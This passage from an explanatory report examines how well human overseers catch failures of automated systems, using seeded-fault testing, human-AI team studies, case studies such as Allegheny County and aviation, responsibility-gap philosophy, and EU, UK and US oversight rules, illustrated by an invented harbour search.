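Now suppose the software company improves the planner, so that only 5 assignments in 10,000 are wrong. The same overseer catches three or four of them and still stops about 500 correct ones, so roughly one intervention in 144 is justified. The overseer is as skilled as before, but learns from experience that their doubts are almost always mistaken. They may well start to hesitate, and so catch a smaller share of the wrong assignments. If the planner instead got 500 assignments in 10,000 wrong, 42% of the same overseer's interventions would be justified.

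Wrong interventions can cancel the benefit of the right ones. If each wrong stop delays the search by two minutes, 498 of them delay it by more than 16 hours. If each caught error saves 20 minutes of searching in the wrong place, 35 catches save less than 12 hours. Overall, this overseer would delay the search by about five hours.

The overseer could turn that loss into a gain by changing only their threshold. The table shows how much time the search gains or loses over the year if their sensitivity stays the same.

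| Threshold for intervening | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Correct assignments stopped | Result if a catch saves 20 minutes | Result if a catch saves 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44% | 1% | 22 | 100 | 4 hours gained | 70 hours gained |
| Middle | 70% | 5% | 35 | 498 | 5 hours lost | 100 hours gained |
| Low | 91% | 20% | 45 | 1,990 | 51 hours lost | 85 hours gained |

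An overseer should intervene only when fairly sure if errors would do little harm, but the same caution wastes their ability to catch errors when the harm would be serious. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, on software that checks pills, describes a case where the threshold for intervening should be low, because a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss could give a patient the wrong drug.

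The harbour authority could also reduce the time lost to each false alarm. If the overseer could query an assignment in 15 seconds without holding up the vehicle, 498 false alarms would take about two hours instead of 16, and the middle threshold would be worth using even when catching a failure saves only 20 minutes.

### Running a test with seeded faults

To observe 29 real errors, the harbour authority would have to wait for about 5,800 assignments, and it might never learn of the ones its overseer missed. A test with seeded faults, which the testers insert deliberately, is quicker and lets the authority count the faults the overseer misses.

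The testers should take the faults from the list of possible failures that the authority drew up when it designed the oversight. Each fault should look the way it would in a real search. For example, the planner might send two drones to the same height, leave out a basin, or route a vessel across a ferry's path. An obvious fault, such as an assignment on dry land, makes the overseer look better at catching failures than they are.

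Afterwards, the testers can use a distinction from Gaube and colleagues to sort the misses by whether the cue was unavailable, unnoticed or misinterpreted. Training the overseer won't help if the ferry's path wasn't on the display, and a brighter display won't help if the path was shown but the overseer thought the ferry had already passed.

Overseers should know that tests happen, but not when. Testers also have to avoid seeding many faults at once to save time. If every tenth assignment is wrong, overseers will expect faults and flag assignments more readily, and their hit rate won't apply to a normal night when one in 200 is wrong. Seeding one fault per shift over several weeks is slower but more realistic. During a live search, the software must keep the seeded assignment from reaching any vehicle.

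For each fault, the testers record when it appeared, when the overseer reacted and when the command took effect. They compare the total time from fault to effect with the time budget, so stopping a bad assignment after 130 seconds counts as a miss if the harm comes at 120. Some faults should appear while the overseer is busy with another task, because an overseer who is waiting for the next fault will react faster. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control.

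The test should continue until the search has recovered. After stopping a bad assignment, the overseer has to check whether other vehicles acted on it, reassign the area and restart the drones. An overseer who stops the drone but forgets the basin it was supposed to search has detected the fault but not recovered from it.

The testers also need correct assignments that look suspicious, and alarms with no fault behind them, to measure the false alarm rate. Saghafian and colleagues report that experienced operators in a study of remote ship monitoring were better at refraining from unnecessary interventions, even with several alarms active. A test containing only faults would not measure this skill.

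### How many trials are enough

Suppose an overseer catches 29 seeded faults in 29 independent trials. If their true hit rate were 90%, the chance of a perfect score would be:

*0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047*

That is less than 5%, and it would be smaller still for any lower hit rate. The result therefore supports a hit rate above 90% with 95% confidence. A perfect score in 28 trials would fall just short, at 5.2%. Stronger claims need many more trials, and so does allowing for a miss:

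| Hit rate to support with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

The authority has to choose the number of trials beforehand. If it repeats the test until somebody gets a perfect score, the confidence level no longer holds. The 29-trial test is also hard to pass. An overseer with a true hit rate of 95% would complete it without a miss only about 23% of the time, so a single miss doesn't show that their hit rate is below 90%.

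An overseer who stopped every assignment would also get a perfect 29 out of 29, so the authority needs a separate test of false alarms. To support a false alarm rate below 5% with the same confidence, the overseer would have to let 59 correct assignments through without stopping any.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If testers show one person the same fault 29 times in a morning, they mostly learn that the person can recognise it after repeated exposure. Results may not carry over from the day shift to the night shift, or from before a software update to after it. The 90% figure applies only to the kinds of fault in the test. Knight Capital's staff could have passed a test on ordinary trading errors and still not known what to do when Power Peg started running again.

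### Are people and AI better together?

Researchers have run many experiments on a closely related question, whether a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that results on different scales could be averaged.

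People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. On average, then, an organisation that cared only about measured performance should have used either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same kind of interface for different tasks:

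| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

The AI got 27 of every 100 hotel reviews wrong. When people worked with it, the errors rose to 31, so people must have introduced four more errors than they corrected. In the bird task, people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

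Newer AI has not removed the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have been the start of an improvement. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, and found much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 results because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples of the work.

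People can also follow a system into errors they would otherwise have avoided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists were misled less, but their accuracy also fell sharply.

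These findings apply most directly to overseers who approve decisions one by one. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Someone who watches a fleet and rarely intervenes has a different job. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, while an overseer may be there to catch one disastrous error in a thousand. An overseer who prevents that error could be worth having even if they slightly lower the average. But an organisation needs something like a seeded-fault test to show that they prevent it, because average accuracy doesn't measure this.

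### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how experienced staff work with wrong scores on real cases. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20 and labeled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", which meant workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Because of the fault, some of the inputs to the scores were wrong, often zero when they should not have been.

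De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones hotline workers had seen. The workers caught many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Of these investigated calls, the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and 15% of the others. That suggests the hotline workers had recognised real need.

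They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong labels, which is slightly higher than their override rate of about a third for all labels. Their other overrides were not necessarily mistakes, because the decision to investigate depends on more than a correct risk score. For instance, a recent investigation of the same family might make another unnecessary.

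De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers succeeded. They heard the call itself and had the access and time to check the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also done the job for years without the tool, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

The case is stronger evidence than a laboratory exercise because the workers were making real decisions about children. However, the wrong scores were not randomly assigned, and many were only slightly wrong. The workers also seem to have corrected individual scores without discovering the fault that caused the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, although the workers might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

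### Airline pilots and the failures nobody counts

Aviation has some of the best evidence that people catch failures, though for a long time hardly anyone collected it. Holbrook and Null, of NASA, note that investigators have implicated human error in up to 80% of accidents, but that pilots also manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. The 20% figure comes from the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US aviation regulator.

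The two percentages are shares of very different totals. Suppose that two flights in a million end in an accident. Human error would then play a part in one or two of them, while pilots would have dealt with malfunctions on 200,000 flights. Anyone who studies only the accidents will conclude that people are the main problem. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA report, warns that airlines and designers base safety decisions on this kind of unrepresentative sample, and that some have used the 80% figure to argue for removing people from the cockpit.

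The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes how airlines can collect the missing data through audits in which an observer rides in the cockpit's spare seat on normal flights and records how the crew works. The harbour authority could do the same by having an observer sit beside the overseer for a few ordinary shifts and note each problem the overseer deals with before it grows. The observer may record catches of failures that testers hadn't thought of, which a catch rate measured with seeded faults leaves out.

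The 20% figure, however, includes only malfunctions that pilots managed, not those they missed, so it doesn't measure how often pilots catch malfunctions. It also doesn't show that 200,000 flights in a million would have crashed without a pilot, because many of the malfunctions may never have threatened the flight. A US government audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, cites an estimate that automation is in use for 90% of flight time, and reports that pilots who are used to it can make errors when something unexpected happens or when they have to fly by hand.

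### What separates the successes from the failures

The people who did well had evidence that the system lacked. Allegheny's workers had the phone call and the correct records. Pilots can compare a faulty reading with other instruments and with how the aircraft is flying. The hotel review testers had only the text that the AI had already analysed, and they were worse than the AI at analysing it.

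Independent evidence helps only if people use it. The radiologists had the mammogram and could read it well, but the wrong suggestion still misled most of them. Allegheny's workers and airline pilots learned to do the work themselves, and had reason to form their own view before accepting the machine's output. That makes automation bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Dividing the work may also help. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided tasks this way beforehand, too few to draw a conclusion. In the harbour search, the planner could calculate the search areas and the overseer could check only for things the planner has no data on, such as a ferry running late. The overseer could then contribute even if the planner is far better at geometry.

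The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over their unaided performance when the AI explained its output. That doesn't necessarily mean they caught more errors, because people who just follow an AI that is usually right will also score better.

All of these comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways at once, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat their own as hypotheses for further experiments. An organisation can use the comparisons to design its oversight, but it still has to test that oversight.

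### Green's objection

Few organisations test whether their oversight catches failures, and the law rarely requires them to. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He argues that most research suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier to adopt algorithms that should never be used.

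As evidence for the first flaw, Green cites London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention. People therefore both follow bad advice and reject good advice.

Green's main example of the second is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. The court worried that the scores might be inaccurate or biased, and relied on judges' discretion as the safeguard. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score isn't allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does change sentences, its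 accuracy matters and a judge's discretion won't correct its errors.

He concludes that officials who trust an algorithm only if people frequently overrule it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. An overseer also gives agencies and vendors somebody else to blame when the algorithm fails.

Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written case that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy enough for what is at stake. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm was. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would need experiments showing that the oversight works, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. After adoption,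 the agency would have to keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

### Replies to Green

Allegheny's hotline is the obvious counterexample to the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Green mentions it, but gives more weight to the studies that point the other way. Sterz and colleagues also note cases in which operators identified a system's errors. Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that oversight can create a false sense of security, but observes that there is no general assessment of overseers' reliability. People trust algorithms too much in some settings and too little in others, and their expertise also matters. On this evidence, Green's first claim is too broad. Some people can oversee some systems, and results from one setting don't easily apply to another.

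That reply does not undermine Green's remedy. If overseers' performance varies so much, an organisation has more reason to test its own. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would not justify a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as mass surveillance. Measuring how often overseers catch failures cannot resolve that objection.

Cost is the more practical difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares tests like these with checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have had training on automation bias, but neither fact shows that they catch errors. A proper experiment can show this, but it needs specialists and money, its results may not apply elsewhere, and it may need repeating whenever the software or staff change. Small companies would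 struggle most. The paper suggests combining the two, with experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer.

A better rule might be to decide whether to run the experiment by how much harm a missed failure could do. A clear checklist can still be wrong, and the organisations most confident in their oversight may never have tested it. Where a missed failure could kill someone, an organisation should have to run the experiment whatever the checklist shows.

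Regulators have accepted part of Green's argument. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that adding a person to a decision does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. For software agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence that failures are detected, recovery is safe and human control is suitable.

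Green wrote about governments making decisions about people, where the right answer is often disputed and some kind of public vote seems appropriate. Machines that move through a harbour are easier to test, because everyone can agree that a drone should not hit a mast. Public approval of each new planner would be excessive for a harbour, but the burden of proof could be the same. The harbour authority would run the seeded faults before the first real search, and someone other than the planner's supplier would judge the results. If the overseers caught only 70% of the faults, the authority could add an automatic check for the kinds they missed, or limit the planner to giving advice until the overseers did better.

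## Naming who answers for each decision before deployment

If an overseer catches 70% of a planner's errors, somebody has to answer for the other 30%. If the organisations involved wait until after an accident to decide who, each has a reason to blame another. They can agree beforehand, but some philosophers doubt that there is always a person who can fairly answer for what an autonomous system does.

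### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People usually hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it was faulty. Both judgements assume that someone could predict the machine's behaviour and had enough control to change it. A machine that keeps learning in use follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change from day to day. Matthias concluded that neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over such a machine to deserve blame for its actions.

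Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine what it does. The commander did not order the attack and may have been unable to foresee it. The weapon can't be responsible either, because it can't be punished. Because Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

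Blame is missing from both arguments. A person normally deserves blame only if they were capable of acting responsibly, contributed to the harm, and did something wrong without an excuse. When an autonomous system causes harm, everyone who contributed may have acted reasonably.

### Replies to Matthias and Sparrow

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in 2016 by comparing weapons with other engineered products, such as bridges. Society tolerates some rate of failure in these products. The makers are to blame if a product fails more often than the standard allows, and the regulator is to blame if the standard was too lax. If everyone did their job and the product still kills somebody, nobody is to blame, as with some bridge collapses.

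Johannes Himmelreich (2019) disputes the claim that commanders lack control over the harm. He argues that being in command can make a superior morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, much as it can for what subordinates do. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a responsibility gap. He describes responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technology.

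Much of the disagreement depends on whether knowingly taking a risk makes a person responsible for the outcome, and it often does. A contractor that flies a drone in fog, knowing that its camera software fails in fog, can't excuse itself because nobody could predict which mast the drone would hit. Matthias's argument also applies better to a system that learns in the field than to one that changes only through company updates, since the company can test each version. When people tested carefully, set sensible limits and still caused harm, there may be nobody to blame, but someone can still be accountable in Bovens's sense.

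Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon in advance, even for actions they could not be causally linked to. This would guarantee that someone is answerable. But an organisation could use this arrangement to hire someone to take the blame, so whoever accepts responsibility needs the power to refuse the deployment.

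### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a nearby human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, a US nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. It also found poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control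 room. Blaming only "operator error" leaves out these problems, which the plant's owner and designers could have changed.

A crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. When no one has decided who answers for a failure, the person at the screen is easy to blame because they are easy to find and their last action is usually in the log. The remote agent in the Austin school bus incident came close to this position when a headline attributed the incident to "human error" before investigators had determined the cause.

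A person who takes the blame for a failure is in a crumple zone only if they lacked the authority, information or time to prevent it. If a vessel drifts towards a pier for four minutes, with an alarm sounding and a working stop control, an overseer who ignores the alarm to watch a film has all three and deserves much of the blame. An organisation can check for all three before it names anyone, using the time test and the results of its seeded-fault tests.

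### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing.* At least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

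They adapted these conditions from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Neither condition requires anyone to be at the controls. In the invented harbour search, a drone that climbs when a swimmer appears beneath it is tracking its overseer's reason not to injure anyone, even if the overseer is looking elsewhere.

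The underwater vehicle fails the tracking condition when a diver enters its area, because it can't detect divers and so can't respond to the survey firm's reason to avoid them. The tracking condition is therefore more demanding than Wood's account, which could still count the firm as in control. The condition also leads to a practical remedy, such as fitting a sonar that detects divers.

Tracing can fail even when the people involved have enough knowledge between them to foresee a failure. Suppose the planner discards any sighting more than five minutes old. An engineer at the software company knows this, but doesn't know that the harbour's vessels sometimes report sightings six minutes late. The harbour authority's search coordinator knows about the late reports but not about the five-minute rule. If the planner then discards a late sighting and sends everyone away from the missing person,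 neither the engineer nor the coordinator could have foreseen it. The two organisations could have prevented this by exchanging the two facts beforehand.

The conditions help less when people's reasons conflict. The coordinator wants the search to go quickly and the contractor doesn't want to lose a drone. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later arranged reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour, from an operator's immediate intentions to the values of a society. They also accepted that several people, and even companies or states, can share control. Their scale helps sort the reasons, but someone still has to decide which take priority in a particular search.

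### Three layers before, during and after use

Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum argue that most accounts of meaningful human control concentrate too narrowly on one operator and one machine. Their framework for autonomous weapons adds the institutions around them. It has a technical layer for the machine, a socio-technical layer for the people who work with it, and a governance layer for the bodies that supervise those people. They divide each layer into the periods before, during and after use, which gives nine places to look for control. For ordinary weapons, they filled all nine with instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use:

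| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's process for choosing targets | Evaluation for parliament |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement; limits on the area | A forward air controller directs the release of weapons | A report on each use, which goes to prosecutors through the military police |
| Technical | Setting that determines how freely a weapon may fire | Guidance that corrects a missile in flight | Assessment of the damage |

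An autonomous weapon leaves two of these places poorly covered while it is in use. In the socio-technical layer, people set the weapon's goal, but no one controls the particular actions it takes to pursue it. In the governance layer, no independent institution monitors the weapon. The targeting process doesn't fill this role, because the military runs it without outside supervision.

Verdiesen and colleagues also describe three ways in which accountability can fail. The examples here come from the harbour search:

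- *Technical gap.* Nobody can retrieve what the system did. The underwater vehicle overwrites its log, so the survey firm can't explain why it turned.
- *Socio-technical gap.* The information exists, but the people who have to answer can't interpret it or have no motive to try. The drone overseer has a log that only the software company's engineers can read.
- *Governance gap.* Someone could explain what happened, but no institution requires them to. The contractor knows why a drone fell and no one has the right to ask.

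A governance gap can also hurt junior staff, who have no institution to protect them when their superiors shift the blame downwards.

The framework makes it harder to overlook decisions people made long before the operation. But a live independent monitor would rarely help in a case like the Tornado's, where the whole engagement took about a minute. A monitor with the authority to suspend a battery could do more over days, for instance if it found that the battery kept misclassifying aircraft. Verdiesen and colleagues leave the design of such a mechanism to later work.

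They also found that lessons from Dutch missions often fail to reach the next mandate, partly because the Netherlands writes the review while the UN or NATO writes the mandate. The harbour's four organisations have a similar problem. Even if all nine places are filled, the survey firm might be the only one that reviews a dive, and the software company might never see the result.

### The EU: designing for oversight and assigning it

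The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for the oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

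The division makes sense, because a deployer can't add a stop control to software it didn't write, and a provider can't choose the deployer's staff. But Article 14 allows a provider to build an oversight measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. A provider could write "an operator must watch the screen at all times" in the instructions instead of building an alarm. That might not satisfy a regulator, since the measures have to suit the risk, but until somebody challenged it, the deployer would have to find someone to do an almost impossible job.

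These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act, and its recitals mention delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

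Even then, the two articles will not apply directly to many autonomous machines. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act, shows that only a few of the Act's provisions cover high-risk AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I. That section includes cars, uncrewed aircraft and marine equipment, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into it. The separate rules for each sector can still impose oversight requirements on these products. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

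If the invented harbour were in the EU, the planner might be the part the Act most clearly covers. Annex III includes systems used to dispatch emergency first-response services, and sending rescue drones to search areas could count as dispatching such a service. The software company would then be the provider and the harbour authority the deployer. If the authority put its own name on the planner or substantially modified it, the authority would take on the provider's duties as well.

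Article 17 also requires a provider to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. This is close to a responsibility table, but it covers only one company, so the harbour authority would still have to work out who answers for what happens between the software company's planner and the contractor's drones.

### The UK: self-driving cars and meaningful involvement

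The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it harder to blame a person who was supposed to be watching. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't rely on a watchful driver to make an unsafe car acceptable.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that answers for how the car drives. A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives during that time, but they keep other duties, such as having insurance. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting problems and responding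 to them.

Under the Act, a car can also issue a "transition demand" that gives the user-in-charge a period in which to take control. Their immunity lasts until they take over or the period ends, and the car has to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. If the period were only ten seconds, a driver could become answerable before they had recovered from another task and understood the road. Most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 ministers said they expected to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

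For automated decisions about people, UK data protection law instead tests whether a person had "meaningful involvement" in the decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, examined how well such protections work in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own objective view rather than simply adopting the system's. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act in the time available.

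Crick also argues that people affected by a decision need to know that AI was involved and have somewhere to challenge the decision. The overseer can't provide that alone, which is another reason to name a forum before deployment.

The committee found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to prevent harm. It wants those best able to prevent harm to be responsible for it. It recommends that everyone in the supply chain be required to exercise due diligence over high-risk systems, according to their role and the seriousness of the risk, and that such systems require approval before anyone can provide or deploy them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). These recommendations to the government are not law.

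Choosing the party "best able to prevent harm" is a good rule for deciding who answers, but that party differs from one decision to the next. The software company is best able to fix the planner's five-minute rule, and the harbour authority is best able to know when the ferry leaves. If a law imposed only a general duty of diligence on everyone, a forum would again face the problem of many hands.

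### US weapons: human judgement and who exercises it

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from these reviews some operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vessels against sudden or mass attacks, and this exemption seems to cover Patriot in automatic mode.

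The phrase "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Some flexibility is useful, since a ship under missile attack and a drone following one suspect call for different kinds of judgement. But after a bad strike, both the officer and the forum reviewing it could struggle to establish whether the officer's level of judgement was appropriate.

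In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the requirement more specific. Systems would have to let a human operator supervise them, provide enough monitoring data, and include ways to intervene, end an attack and return to manual control. They would also have to keep records of how they select targets. The draft would write the existing review process into law and prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It mostly follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, with substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

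These requirements would help give operators real power, but a termination control doesn't help if the attack is over in two seconds, or if the weapon is under water and out of contact. The committee's draft also refers to the "ultimate human responsibility" of commanders and operators together. It could be clearer about which of them answers when a commander chose the area, an operator watched the screen and the weapon picked the wrong target.

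### Would one command make it clearer who answers?

The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, US Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that sets the timetable. The Pentagon intends to nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027 and to bring the command to its first level of operational readiness by 1 October 2027. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the plan in September, but a new command of this kind needs legislation from Congress. The Senate committee's draft bill also recommends a command for robotics and autonomous systems.

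A single military command could reduce the number of organisations that share responsibility for preparing a system. Suppose an Air Force drone sends a target's position to a Navy drone boat, and the boat hits a fishing vessel because the two machines use different map coordinates. At present, each service can say that its own machine worked. If one headquarters sets the standards and trains the crews, Congress can ask its commander why nobody tested the machines together. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, in which the head of an organisation answers for everyone in it.

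It is less clear that the command would answer for how anyone uses the boat. In the US system, the services generally recruit, train and equip forces, and combatant commanders direct them in operations. The memo describes the new command's mission mainly as working with the joint force and industry to build and sustain uncrewed systems. Hegseth has also promised the command "service-like authorities". If a regional commander orders the mission, the people who prepared the boat still have to hand it over to the people who use it. Both groups need to know, for example, that the boat's coordinates are unreliable near the coast.

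The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 shows that a chain of command can fail at this kind of handover even within one service. An Army officer ordered Army batteries to "ready" their launchers, which unintentionally let the launchers fire. A new headquarters would not have prevented this without an agreement on what "ready" meant in each mode.

Concentrating authority also has a drawback. A command that writes the requirements, buys the systems and trains the operators has fewer outsiders to object when something looks unsafe. The Senate draft would leave realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities to the command if Congress doesn't pass the legislation. That might be quicker, but whoever is holding officials to account would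 then have to read the delegations to find out who was in charge of what.

A single command would probably make it clearer who answers for preparing multi-domain systems, but it would do much less to clarify who answers for a particular attack. The military would still need to name a person for each decision, as would a harbour with no common commander.

### A poor table for the harbour search

A responsibility table lists the decisions in an operation and who answers for each. The invented harbour authority, drone contractor, survey firm and software company might begin with something like this:

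| Decision | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Dividing the harbour into search areas | The planner |
| Keeping the drones apart | The drone overseers |
| Sending the underwater vehicle on its next dive | The planner and the survey firm |
| Safety of the search as a whole | All parties |

Every row has an entry, but some entries don't establish who answers for the decision. The planner is software, so it can't explain itself to a forum, and "all parties" lets each company blame the other three.

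The row for the next dive contains a responsibility gap, because it lets the underwater vehicle start a dive without anyone's approval. Suppose the vehicle injures a rescue diver. The survey firm can truthfully say that the planner chose the area, the software company that its contract leaves safe use to the customer, and the harbour authority that the survey firm operates the vehicle.

To fix this, the companies have to create a decision that someone can make. The vehicle now waits at the surface until the survey firm's dive supervisor releases it, and the supervisor must first get confirmation from the search coordinator that the new area is clear of divers. The supervisor answers for the release and the coordinator for the information about divers.

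Under the row on keeping the drones apart, an overseer would answer for a collision that happens too fast for them to prevent, which would make them a moral crumple zone. The log would show that they did nothing, which would look like negligence to anyone who hadn't read the time budget.

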